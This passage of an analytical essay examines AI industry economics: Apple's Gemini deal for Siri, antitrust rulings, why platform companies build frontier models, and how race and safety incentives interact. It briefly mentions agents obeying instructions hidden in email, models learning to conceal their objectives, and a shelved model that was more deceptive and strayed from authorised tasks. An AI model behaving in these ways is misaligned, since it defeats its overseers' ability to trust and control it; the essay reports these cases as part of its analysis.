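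Some restrictions are reasonable, because an agent that can read email and control apps may follow instructions that a criminal has hidden in a message. Warnings can protect people from this, so Apple has a fair case for requiring some. A better sign of unfair treatment would be if Siri and an outside agent with the same powers had different warnings.

### When one developer supplies competing companies

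Google also gains bargaining power by supplying companies that compete with one another. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* analyses how much a developer in this position earns from fees for fine-tuning and inference. For example, Harvey and Thomson Reuters both fine-tune OpenAI's models to make legal assistants.

The analysis compares policies that strengthen competition on price, such as requiring companies to show the full price upfront, with policies that strengthen competition on quality, such as banning misleading claims about what an AI product can do. Stronger price competition can raise the customers' profits and lower the developer's, while stronger quality competition always raises the developer's profit and lowers its customers'.

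For example, suppose a company could attract 10,000 more users by spending $300,000 on fine-tuning. If it makes $50 on each user, it earns $500,000 and the work is worthwhile. If price competition reduces that margin to $20, it would earn only $200,000, so it doesn't pay for the work and the developer loses the fine-tuning fee.

Competition on quality can push companies into an expensive race. Suppose two companies split $400 million of gross profit equally, and each can pay the model developer $40 million for fine-tuning. If users can easily judge quality, a company that fine-tunes alone gets 65 percent of the profit, or $260 million, and keeps $220 million after paying the developer. Its competitor gets $140 million, but can raise that to $160 million by fine-tuning too. Each company then ends up with $160 million instead of $200 million, and the developer collects $80 million in fees.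 If users were poor judges of quality and the better product won only 55 percent, neither company would gain by paying for fine-tuning.

These examples simplify the paper's model, in which the companies and the developer also choose their prices. In the full model, stronger quality competition always benefits users. Stronger price competition benefits them only when computing or preparing the data is expensive, because otherwise the loss of quality outweighs the lower prices. As computing gets cheaper, users and the developer gain, while the companies in between may lose.

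For phones, this implies that Google would gain if Apple and Samsung began to compete mainly on whose assistant is better, because each would have to buy more from Google to keep up with the other. But the paper has only one developer, and its customers have to fine-tune and run the model on the developer's machines. Apple does much of this work itself and can buy from another developer. Samsung's position may be closer to that of the customers in the paper.

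### Court rulings on Google's search payments

American courts may soon change the financial relationship between Apple and Google. Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. His remedies, which PPC Land reports will last six years, let Google keep paying for default placement but require it to share certain search data with competitors. That data could help other search companies, and AI developers that answer questions from the web, become more credible alternatives to Google for Apple.

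Both sides have appealed. In July the government's lawyers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision on payments (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states that joined the case argue that Google would otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of its past conduct (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the whole verdict overturned, arguing that it competed on merit (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

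A ban on Google's payments to be Safari's default search engine would hurt Apple and might benefit Google. For every $100 of advertising revenue from Safari searches, Google now pays Apple $36 and keeps $64. Under a ban, Google would be better off if it kept more than 64 percent of that revenue, which it might well do because many people would choose Google anyway. Apple would lose about $20 billion a year, most of it profit, unless another search company paid for the position.

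A ban would also remove one of Apple's reasons to keep people searching on Google, because Apple would no longer lose advertising revenue when Siri answered a question instead. Singh notes that the court found the search agreement had weakened Apple's incentive to develop its own search engine, and she expects the Gemini agreement to similarly weaken its incentive to develop its own AI models.

Singh also thinks that Gemini's place inside Siri could shut out other developers, as default placement did in search, even if the contract isn't exclusive. Users may not be able to change the model behind Siri the way they can change their search engine. Apple could reply that it also chooses its camera lenses without asking customers, but Singh answers that a model has more influence than a lens over what people read and buy.

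Unlike in the search case, Apple pays Google here. But if Google charged less than its costs to win the position, the discount would work much like a payment for default placement. Nobody outside the two companies knows whether it did. Singh worries more about timing. Developers still compete strongly, so a court would find little harm to act on now, and by the time the harm is obvious it may be hard to undo.

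### Access rules in Europe

The European Union's Digital Markets Act deals with access more directly by requiring large platform companies, including Apple and Google, to let other companies' services work with theirs and forbidding them to favour their own products. If an outside agent could use the same functions as Siri for free, Apple could charge nothing for them, and developers would have less need to build their own devices.

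Apple can respond by holding back a feature, as it did with Siri AI on European iPhones. Drecksler says the reasons were regulatory. Withholding the feature denies competitors a chance to demand equal access, but also leaves European iPhone owners with the old Siri. Apple will find it harder to keep refusing equal access if those owners start buying other phones because of this, but it can wait if they keep buying iPhones and use ChatGPT or Claude as ordinary apps.

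## Why do other platform companies build frontier models?

Apple reportedly pays about $1 billion a year to use one of the best models. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX also control products through which people reach AI, but together they spent about $227 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If a platform company does better by buying a model than by building one, either these five are making an expensive mistake or their businesses differ from Apple's in ways that make building worthwhile.

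Capital expenditure is a poor measure of how hard a company is trying to build the best model, because it mostly goes on data centres and chips, which the company can use to train its own model, run somebody else's, or rent out. Amazon spends the most of the five, but many of its cloud customers come for Anthropic's Claude.

### Google can share the bill

Google uses Gemini in search, its cloud, Android and products for outside customers such as Apple. Suppose staying at the frontier costs $20 billion a year, as in the earlier make-or-buy example, and Google keeps half of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. Gemini then has to bring in $40 billion of extra revenue a year to cover that cost. At third-quarter rates, search revenue alone would have to rise 16 percent, or cloud revenue alone 33 percent. Their combined revenue would have to rise only 11 percent.

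Google's cloud business has grown by much more than that. Its third-quarter revenue was about $15.6 billion higher than a year earlier, and Xinhua reports that its operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion. But Google would have had some of this growth without Gemini, because it also rents chips to Anthropic and other developers.

The evidence from search is mixed. Pichai told investors that AI was behind the fastest growth in search queries in five years. But advertisers pay for clicks, and *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paid clicks rose 8 percent in the third quarter, compared with 11 percent over the first nine months. Each click also cost 4 percent more, and the two increases account for nearly all of the 12 percent rise in search revenue. Many of the extra queries are probably ones that no advertiser wants to pay for.

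Google also has to protect Search, which brings in half of Alphabet's revenue. If a tenth of that search revenue moved to ChatGPT, Alphabet would lose about $25 billion a year. Google could in principle compete using a model bought from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would then depend on a company that wants the same users. Apple doesn't have this problem with Google, since people who like Gemini still need a phone.

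Building frontier models is straining even Google's finances. In *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, Gerut (2026) reports that capital expenditure reached a record $51.4 billion in the quarter and free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031. That is more than Anthropic has promised to pay, but Alphabet had an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the quarter to help cover them.

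### Microsoft and Amazon sell other companies' models

Microsoft mainly sells software and cloud computing to businesses. Its cloud platform, Azure, took in $33.2 billion in the September quarter, 48 percent more than a year earlier, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Capital expenditure was $45.2 billion, and 陆's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026) puts the total for 2026 at about $170 billion.

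An October 2025 agreement gives Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Microsoft has also offered Claude in its Copilot assistant since September 2025, and it trains its own family of models, called MAI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in July that models are "an input", and he presented Microsoft's products as the best place for companies to use any model while keeping control of their data (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*). Nadella has an interest in this view because models complement the software and computers that Microsoft sells. Apple could say much the same about Siri as Nadella said about Microsoft's products.

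Training its own MAI models gives Microsoft a cheaper way to handle routine requests and a fallback that strengthens its position in negotiations with OpenAI before 2032. It doesn't need the best model for either purpose, and its first large attempt, MAI-1-preview, wasn't close. That model entered LMArena, a public ranking where people vote on anonymous answers, in 13th place in August 2025. Later MAI models may have done better, but Microsoft still relies on outside suppliers for much of its most demanding work.

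Amazon gets most of its revenue from retail and most of its profit from the cloud. Amazon Web Services (AWS) brought in $46.0 billion of its $201.9 billion in sales in the third quarter but $17.8 billion of its $28.1 billion in operating income, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Chief executive Andy Jassy still expects capital expenditure of $220 billion this year, up from $128 billion in 2025. That includes robots and satellites as well as data centres, as D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Amazon's free cash flow over the past twelve months was minus $42.4 billion.

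Jassy calls AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in each of the next two years. But he also expects six to eight frontier models of similar quality within two or three years, and he thinks most companies will use several, sometimes within one application (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Amazon sells access to many models through a service called Bedrock. If Jassy is right, Amazon would gain a great deal from selling access to all the leading models, but little from owning one of them.

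Amazon trains its own models, including the Nova family and Ergo, which trails the frontier by nearly six months. But Alexa+, the version of its voice assistant that it announced in February 2025, uses both Nova and Claude. Amazon has also combined its own models with a supplier's, then, in the part of its business that most resembles Apple's.

Amazon also owns part of Anthropic. It had invested $8 billion by the end of 2024, and in the third quarter of 2025 it recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its investment. Amazon doesn't have to train a better model than Claude to make money from frontier AI, because it can gain from Claude's success by renting computers to Anthropic, selling Claude on Bedrock and holding Anthropic shares.

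### Meta has no cloud business to fall back on

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Its capital expenditure was $34.9 billion in the third quarter, or 54 percent of its revenue, and it expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion this year. Free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion a year earlier to minus $2.1 billion, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

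Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, says he wants to own the technology because it is "about being able to build the best things". *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple's terms* (Wallace, 2026) traces this to Meta's years of depending on Apple and Google, whose phones carry its apps. In 2021 Apple began letting iPhone owners block apps from tracking them, a change Meta said would cost it about $10 billion in 2022.

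That explains why Zuckerberg dislikes depending on others, but a frontier model would not have stopped Apple from changing its rules. Muse, Meta's new AI agent, still reaches most people as an app on a phone that runs Apple's or Google's software. Meta's glasses address the problem more directly, because Meta controls what runs on them. Meta plans to bring Muse to the glasses, so a good model could help if it leads more people to buy them.

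Platform companies may also build frontier models because doing so costs less than paying another company to serve billions of people. *Meta Earnings*, an analyst's note from late 2025, argues that running another company's model at Meta's scale is "not economically feasible". If 3 billion people each sent Meta one short request a day, the computing would cost $5.5 billion a year at the half-cent serving cost used earlier. At 3.6 cents, the list price for such a request to Claude Fable 5.2, Meta would pay $39 billion. The $34 billion difference would more than pay for staying at the frontier.

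But no customer of that size would pay the list price. If a supplier charged 20 percent more than its serving cost, Meta would pay only $1.1 billion a year to use the model. It could also download an open-weight model and pay no fee per request. The analyst's argument therefore holds only if the best developers refuse to sell to Meta cheaply and the free models aren't good enough. Google might well refuse, since it is Meta's largest competitor in advertising.

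Frontier models might also help advertising businesses. Meta's advertising revenue rose by 26 percent in the third quarter, and its Muse models made it cheaper to process content in offline evaluations, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). AI that ranks posts and chooses advertisements may well have contributed to the revenue growth, but the quarter ended before Meta released Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model, on 12 October.

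The Muse agent could become a business of its own. It browses the web, fills in forms and buys things for its users. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up within about six weeks, and roughly a quarter of them used it daily (董, 2026, *扎克伯格杀回来了，但Meta还没赢*). More than a quarter of users had shopped with it, and the average purchase was over $200.

If 2.5 million people each made one $200 purchase a week through Muse and Meta took a 5 percent commission, Meta would earn $1.3 billion a year, about 1 percent of its capital expenditure this year. To pay for itself, Muse would need far more users, higher commissions or a large increase in advertising revenue. It could also reduce advertising revenue, because people would see fewer advertisements if an agent did their shopping.

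Independent tests put Meta's new models well behind the leaders. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), Artificial Analysis gives Muse Wonder 44 on its Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The 44 doesn't apply to Muse Wonder Full, a stronger version, so the real gap may be smaller. Muse Ember, which Meta had added by 9 November, scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task. Ember may be more useful than Wonder to a company that answers billions of requests for free, and a company can make a model like Ember without having the best model.

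Meta is also on its second attempt to build a frontier model. It invested heavily in its Llama models, but they "ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley", according to *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026). Meta then hired a new team of researchers. Zuckerberg said in October that he had approved spending $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone knew whether it would work. Meta's finance chief warned him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026).

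Her warning makes sense because Meta has had no cloud customers to take over its unused machines. Zuckerberg estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build. At that price, the five gigawatts planned for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana would cost $250 billion to $300 billion, roughly a year of Meta's revenue. Zuckerberg has since confirmed that Meta will start a cloud business. When Bloomberg first reported the plan in July, Meta's shares rose by more than 10 percent, while those of CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computers, fell by about as much (The News International, 2026, *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power*). Investors apparently saw a lot of value in Meta having another use for its chips.

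### SpaceX and the business of renting to rivals

SpaceX became a model developer in February 2026, when it merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models. Musk said the companies merged because AI would eventually need data centres in space. SpaceX's data centres are still on the ground, and its best customers include some competitors.

SpaceX's AI division took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter, about half of the company's revenue and nearly three times as much as in the second quarter. That includes payments for computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, which would come to about $3.75 billion for the quarter, or half of the AI revenue. The division's capital expenditure was $16.4 billion, more than twice its revenue.

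SpaceX rents scarce chips to Anthropic, a rival, under a lease worth $15 billion a year. To justify keeping those chips for Grok, it would have to earn at least that much more from its own AI products. The division's other revenue, including what Google pays, is about $15 billion a year, so SpaceX would need to roughly double it. That would be difficult with a model that Musk said in November, before its release, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to *International Business Times UK*.

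The drawback for SpaceX is that Anthropic can use the leased capacity to make better models and take customers from Grok. But refusing the lease would protect SpaceX only if Anthropic couldn't get similar capacity elsewhere, and Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each of these four companies keeps all the rent it collects, but shares the sales lost to a stronger Anthropic with every other developer. A company acting alone therefore has a good reason to rent to a rival, even if all four would sell more of their own models by refusing together.

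Google's position is the oddest because it leases chips to Anthropic, owns shares in it and competes with it, while also renting computers from SpaceX. Every chip it leases to Anthropic is one it can't use for Gemini. But if Claude beats Gemini, Google still collects the rent and gains on its shares, so it loses much less than it would if it were only a competitor.

Renting hardware to AI developers is riskier than it looks from the revenue figures. The analyst Craig Moffett argues that SpaceX's expansion needs customers outside the technology industry, and the company hasn't said how much revenue it gets from such customers (EconoTimes, 2026, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*). If Anthropic gave its 90 days' notice, SpaceX would need new customers for a lot of hardware, at a time when other companies that rent out hardware might be losing the same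 kind of customer. Analysts expect SpaceX's capital expenditure to rise from about $70 billion this year to $197 billion in 2028.

Microsoft's position with OpenAI is similar to SpaceX's with Anthropic. OpenAI paid Microsoft about $10 billion in the September quarter, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That figure needs better confirmation, but it is plausible because OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute this year. It would be 11 percent of Microsoft's quarterly revenue, a loss Microsoft could survive far more easily than SpaceX could survive losing Anthropic.

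### Samsung buys and Xiaomi trains

Samsung, like Apple, makes its own phones, but it also sells appliances and memory chips. It introduced its own Gauss models in November 2023, yet two months later launched the Galaxy S24 with features that ran on Google's Gemini. In February 2026 it added an assistant from the AI search company Perplexity for the Galaxy S26. Samsung said it did this because people already use different assistants for different tasks.

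Samsung has other reasons to buy models rather than train its own. It already depends on Google for Android, so training a frontier model would remove only part of that dependence. Samsung is also a leading maker of memory, so it profits from the data-centre boom without training a frontier model. The memory shortage that raised the cost of an iPhone made Samsung's chips more valuable.

Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones, home appliances and electric cars, published the weights of a small model, MiMo-7B, in April 2025. In December it published those of MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters and uses 15 billion of them for each token. Xiaomi wants its AI to work across phones, cars and homes.

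Differences in access to other companies' models don't explain why Xiaomi trained its own, because it could have used a Chinese open-weight model from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, Xiaomi's home market, though phones that Xiaomi sells abroad come with Gemini.

A better explanation is that following the leading developers costs little. Xiaomi spent about 24 billion yuan ($3.3 billion) on all its research and development in 2024, including cars. Even if its budget has grown a lot since then, it can't be spending close to $20 billion a year on models. It can learn from the methods that other Chinese developers publish, and it hired Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models, to lead the MiMo team. In the earlier make-or-buy example, building made sense for a company of Apple's size if it cost $5 billion a year instead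 of $20 billion. Xiaomi is smaller, but it doesn't have to build the best model, and it can use the one it builds in three kinds of product.

Samsung and Xiaomi both train their own models and use Gemini. Xiaomi trains larger models and publishes them, which helps it attract researchers and outside programmers, while Samsung keeps Gauss for its own use. Neither has tried to match the spending of Google or Anthropic.

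### Which conditions favour building?

The table compares the seven companies with Apple. Capital expenditure is for the third quarter of 2026, except Apple's, which is for its last fiscal year. The companies define capital expenditure slightly differently, since some include certain leases.

| Company | Main revenue | Own models | Models and other AI from outside | Capital expenditure (share of revenue) | Reason it gives |
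|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Advertising, cloud | Gemini | Sells Claude in its cloud | $51.4 billion (40%) | AI improves every part of the business |
| Microsoft | Business software, cloud | MAI | OpenAI's models, Claude | $45.2 billion (49%) | Customers want choice and control |
| Amazon | Retail, cloud | Nova, Ergo | Claude and many others | $75.9 billion (38%) | A once-in-a-lifetime opportunity |
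| Meta | Advertising | Muse | Some rented compute | $34.9 billion (54%) | Freedom to build the best products |
| SpaceX | AI and computing, satellite internet | Grok | Bought the coding tool Cursor | $19.6 billion (134%) | AI will need data centres in space |
| Samsung | Devices, memory chips | Gauss | Gemini, Perplexity | Not comparable (mostly chip factories) | People use several assistants |
| Xiaomi | Phones, appliances, cars | MiMo | Gemini outside China | Not comparable (includes car factories) | AI that works across all its products |
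| Apple | iPhone, services | Smaller models | Gemini technology | $9 billion (2%) | Google offered the best foundation |

A cloud business explains most of the spending but little of the model building. Azure and AWS are growing at 48 and 39 percent, and both sell other developers' models. They are also short of machines. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said that demand still exceeded supply, and Jassy said customers were taking Amazon's new capacity almost as fast as it could install it. Training a model therefore uses chips that the company could rent to customers. If 100,000 chips would rent for $3 an hour each, a company that uses them for its own model for a year gives up $2.6 billion of revenue.

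A cloud business helps limit the loss if a model fails. Suppose a company builds a $50 billion data centre for a model that has a 50 percent chance of failing. Without cloud customers, it might recover only $10 billion from the hardware if the model fails, so its expected loss is $20 billion. With them, it might recover $40 billion, which reduces the expected loss to $5 billion. This protection works best if only one company's model fails. If many developers cut their spending at the same time, rents will fall just when data centre owners need the income.

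Google has a strong reason to build its own frontier model because it can spread the cost across several products. That can't be the only reason, since Microsoft and Amazon also have many products and still rely heavily on suppliers for their models. The difference seems to be whether a supplier could threaten the company's main business. OpenAI competes with Google to answer people's questions, so buying from OpenAI would be a serious risk for Google. Anthropic is much less of a threat to Amazon's retail and cloud businesses.

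Fear of depending on other companies drives Meta to build models, but companies with similar experiences have made different choices. Like Meta, Samsung relies on a phone operating system it doesn't control, and it responded by adding suppliers. Microsoft failed in smartphones and now offers several companies' models. An earlier defeat may make a chief executive more willing to build, but it doesn't show which part of the new technology will become scarce.

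Whether a founder controls a company is a fairly good guide to whether it relies on its own models. Zuckerberg and Musk control the votes at their companies, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half of the votes at Alphabet. All three companies rely mainly on their own models. Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder, also controls his company. No founder controls Microsoft, Amazon or Apple, and all three have bought or licensed important models. Samsung fits the pattern less well, because its founder's grandson chairs the company but it buys models.

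Eight companies are too few to prove much, and there are other explanations. Google had been a leader in AI research for years before chatbots became popular, and Microsoft and Amazon invested early in developers whose models they could then sell. But founder control clearly matters at Meta, where Zuckerberg could commit up to $200 billion without proof and without worrying that shareholders would remove him. Meta is now also issuing non-voting shares, which will let it raise money for AI without weakening his control. Founder control makes large bets easier to make but not more likely to succeed. The same freedom let Zuckerberg spend heavily on virtual reality, which the *Meta Earnings* note calls a "scarring" misallocation of capital.

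The record so far suggests that money isn't the main obstacle to building the best model. Anthropic's entire compute bill in the third quarter was $9.9 billion, less than a third of Meta's capital expenditure, yet its best model scores far higher than Meta's Muse Wonder. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic rents its machines and Meta also needs many of its own for advertising and social media. Still, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX have all spent enormous sums, and Apple isn't known to have seriously considered any of their own models for Siri, as it did Google's.

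Any platform company considering building a frontier model should therefore expect a substantial chance that its model will trail the best ones. Amazon and Microsoft can accept that because they earn money when customers choose Claude or ChatGPT. Google would find it much harder to accept, and Meta is only now building the cloud business that would give it another use for its machines.

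## How do these incentives affect the race and the safety of the models?

Safety testing takes time and compute that a developer could spend on making its next model more capable or releasing it sooner. A developer has a strong reason to hurry if its models earn money for only a few months and it has promised to pay for years of compute. Apple is under much less pressure to hurry, but it depends on a supplier that is in the race.

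### Trading caution for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study such a race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of caution *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

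A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its caution by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

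*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. More teams, more enmity or a smaller μ all raise it. A small μ means that teams differ little in capability, so cutting corners is more likely to decide the race.

The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2 and *e* = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
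|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about the teams' capabilities makes this race more dangerous, because a team takes more risks when it knows it is weak, and a leader does the same when it knows its closest rival is near. Lower enmity between teams makes the race safer. With five teams and no information about capabilities, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent.

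Adding competitors can make disaster less likely. If μ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams but 0.5 percent with five. The chance falls because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

These percentages aren't forecasts, and the modelled race differs from the AI market. It has one finish line and one winner, whereas the lead among real developers changes every few months and several of them make money at once. Caution also never helps a team win the modelled race, though a business might well pay more for an AI model that doesn't delete its files. But the race model still shows why large compute commitments could matter for safety. A developer that cannot pay its bills if a rival wins has a high *e*. Google's *e* towards Anthropic is lower because Google owns shares in the company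 and rents computers to it.

### When a rich company buys instead of racing

If Apple buys a model and stops trying to build the best one, the race has one fewer competitor. Going from five teams to four in the no-information case cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 50 percent. That probably overstates Apple's effect, because its own models were far behind. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's caution depends only on its lead over the second-place team, so losing a team at the back makes no difference.

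Apple's payments to a developer can affect safety more than its absence from the race, and they can make the race safer or more dangerous depending on which team receives them. In the full-information case, the leader's caution equals its lead divided by *e*. If *e* is 1 and the leader is 0.6 ahead, the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If Apple's payments raise the leader's capability by 0.2, the leader can be more cautious and the chance falls to 20 percent. If they raise the second team's capability by 0.2 instead, the leader has to hurry and the chance rises to 60 percent.

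Apple's payments are too small to change much. The $1 billion a year it reportedly pays Google would cover less than two days of Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter, and Google probably gets little data from Siri's users. A contract with Anthropic would have had a larger effect, because the $3 billion in the first year would have paid for almost a quarter of Anthropic's research computing, at its spending rate in the first half of 2026.

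### Who pays to prevent accidents?

A travel agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses this example to ask how much the agency and its model provider would each spend to prevent such accidents. In the paper's setup, one provider supplies several competing firms. It first chooses how much safety training to do, which benefits all of them, and then negotiates a fee with each. Each firm can add its own safety training before competing for customers. Only the firms bear the cost of accidents, but the provider still has a reason to prevent them because firms will pay more for a safer model.

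A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β.

Here *n* is the provider's safety data (no longer the number of teams) and *k* is the firm's own. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because general data suits the firm's task less well. The size of *b* reflects how expensive accidents are, and β reflects how quickly more data prevents them. Each firm profits most by aiming for a certain total level of safety and adding whatever the provider hasn't supplied.

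Competition makes firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so part of its gain comes at their expense. However, more competitors reduce each firm's sales and profit, so each firm aims for less safety.

The provider may spend too little on safety. Suppose extra safety training would cost it $6 million and save ten firms $1 million each. The total savings exceed the cost, but if the provider can capture only half of them through higher fees, it gets $5 million and doesn't do the training. The firms would be willing to cover the difference together, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy finds that flat subscription fees encourage the provider to spend more on safety than per-token fees do, because per-token fees make firms use and sell less.

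A provider that spends too little on safety doesn't always make the final products less safe. Suppose the ten firms each want a safety level of 10, the provider and firms pay the same for data, bargaining power is equal and ρ is 0.5. With a flat fee, the provider supplies 2.5 of the 10 and each firm adds 7.5. The total cost would be lowest if the provider supplied 5 and each firm added 5. Customers get the same level of safety either way, but the flat fee makes the total cost about 8 percent higher because the ten firms repeat similar work.

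If a regulator forces the provider in this example to raise its contribution from 2.5 to 5, each firm cuts its own from 7.5 to 5. The industry saves money, but the products are no safer. To make them safer, the regulator must set a requirement above 10 or apply a higher standard to the finished products. Very strict rules can also make firms stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market. Fines and subsidies can both increase safety spending. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on.

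Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly, that the firms are alike, and that AI doesn't let one of them drive out the rest. Tsoy also assumes that safety training costs money but never delays a release or makes a model less useful, so the analysis doesn't describe a race. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, the main concern of Armstrong and colleagues.

That last omission is serious, because a company's profits don't reflect harm it could never pay for. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A firm can train its chatbot to give better advice on cancellations, but it can do much less about a supplier's model that has learned to hide what it is doing. The provider's spending may be the only protection against that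 kind of risk.

### Slowing down, but only together

In September, Dario Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also said that commercial incentives could make those risks worse. But Anthropic does not plan to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will accept embedded evaluators (outside inspectors who work inside a developer), but that the other measures have to apply across the industry. Anthropic took a similar position in June, when Fortune (2026) reported that it would support a pause only if several leading developers in multiple countries stopped "under the same conditions".

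A company might want a slowdown and still refuse to go first. Suppose two developers each have a new model that needs three more months of tests. If both release now, they earn $10 billion each, and if both wait, they earn $9 billion each. If only one waits, it earns $4 billion and the other earns $16 billion. Each untested release also costs both companies $3 billion on average, because an accident at one would damage trust in the other.

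| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Company releases now | $4 billion | $13 billion |
| Company waits | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The company does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Yet both would earn more than twice as much if both waited than if both released now. But if accidents from each untested release cost both companies $8 billion on average, either would wait even if the other didn't.

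Outside investors can't easily force Anthropic to keep racing if it decides to slow down alone. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in its case the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Shareholders therefore aren't the main obstacle to slowing down, though they can refuse to give Anthropic more money, and customers can leave.

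Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei proposed the slowdown. This is a fair reason for suspicion, since a slowdown that kept every company in its current place would benefit the leader. The proposal could still be right, but Anthropic's lead is a good reason to let someone else set its terms.

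Amodei turned to legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Pacing also has support at other companies. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Its signatories include chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

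The speed limit would restrict the self-improving AI that Anthropic says in its prospectus it needs to keep up with its rivals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* traces how its staff went from writing code themselves to giving agents hours of work. The next step may be "closing the loop", when agents build and train the models that replace them. Anthropic can consistently pursue self-improving AI and support the limit, because a limit on everyone would also remove the threat from rivals. But until such a limit exists, the company has a strong commercial reason to keep pursuing it.

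Faster research could also make safety harder to check. According to Nolan, Anthropic says in the prospectus that its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research", and that a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) could undermine that work. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure their alignment.

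### OpenAI shelves a model

Developers don't base every release decision on revenue. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had not met its standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

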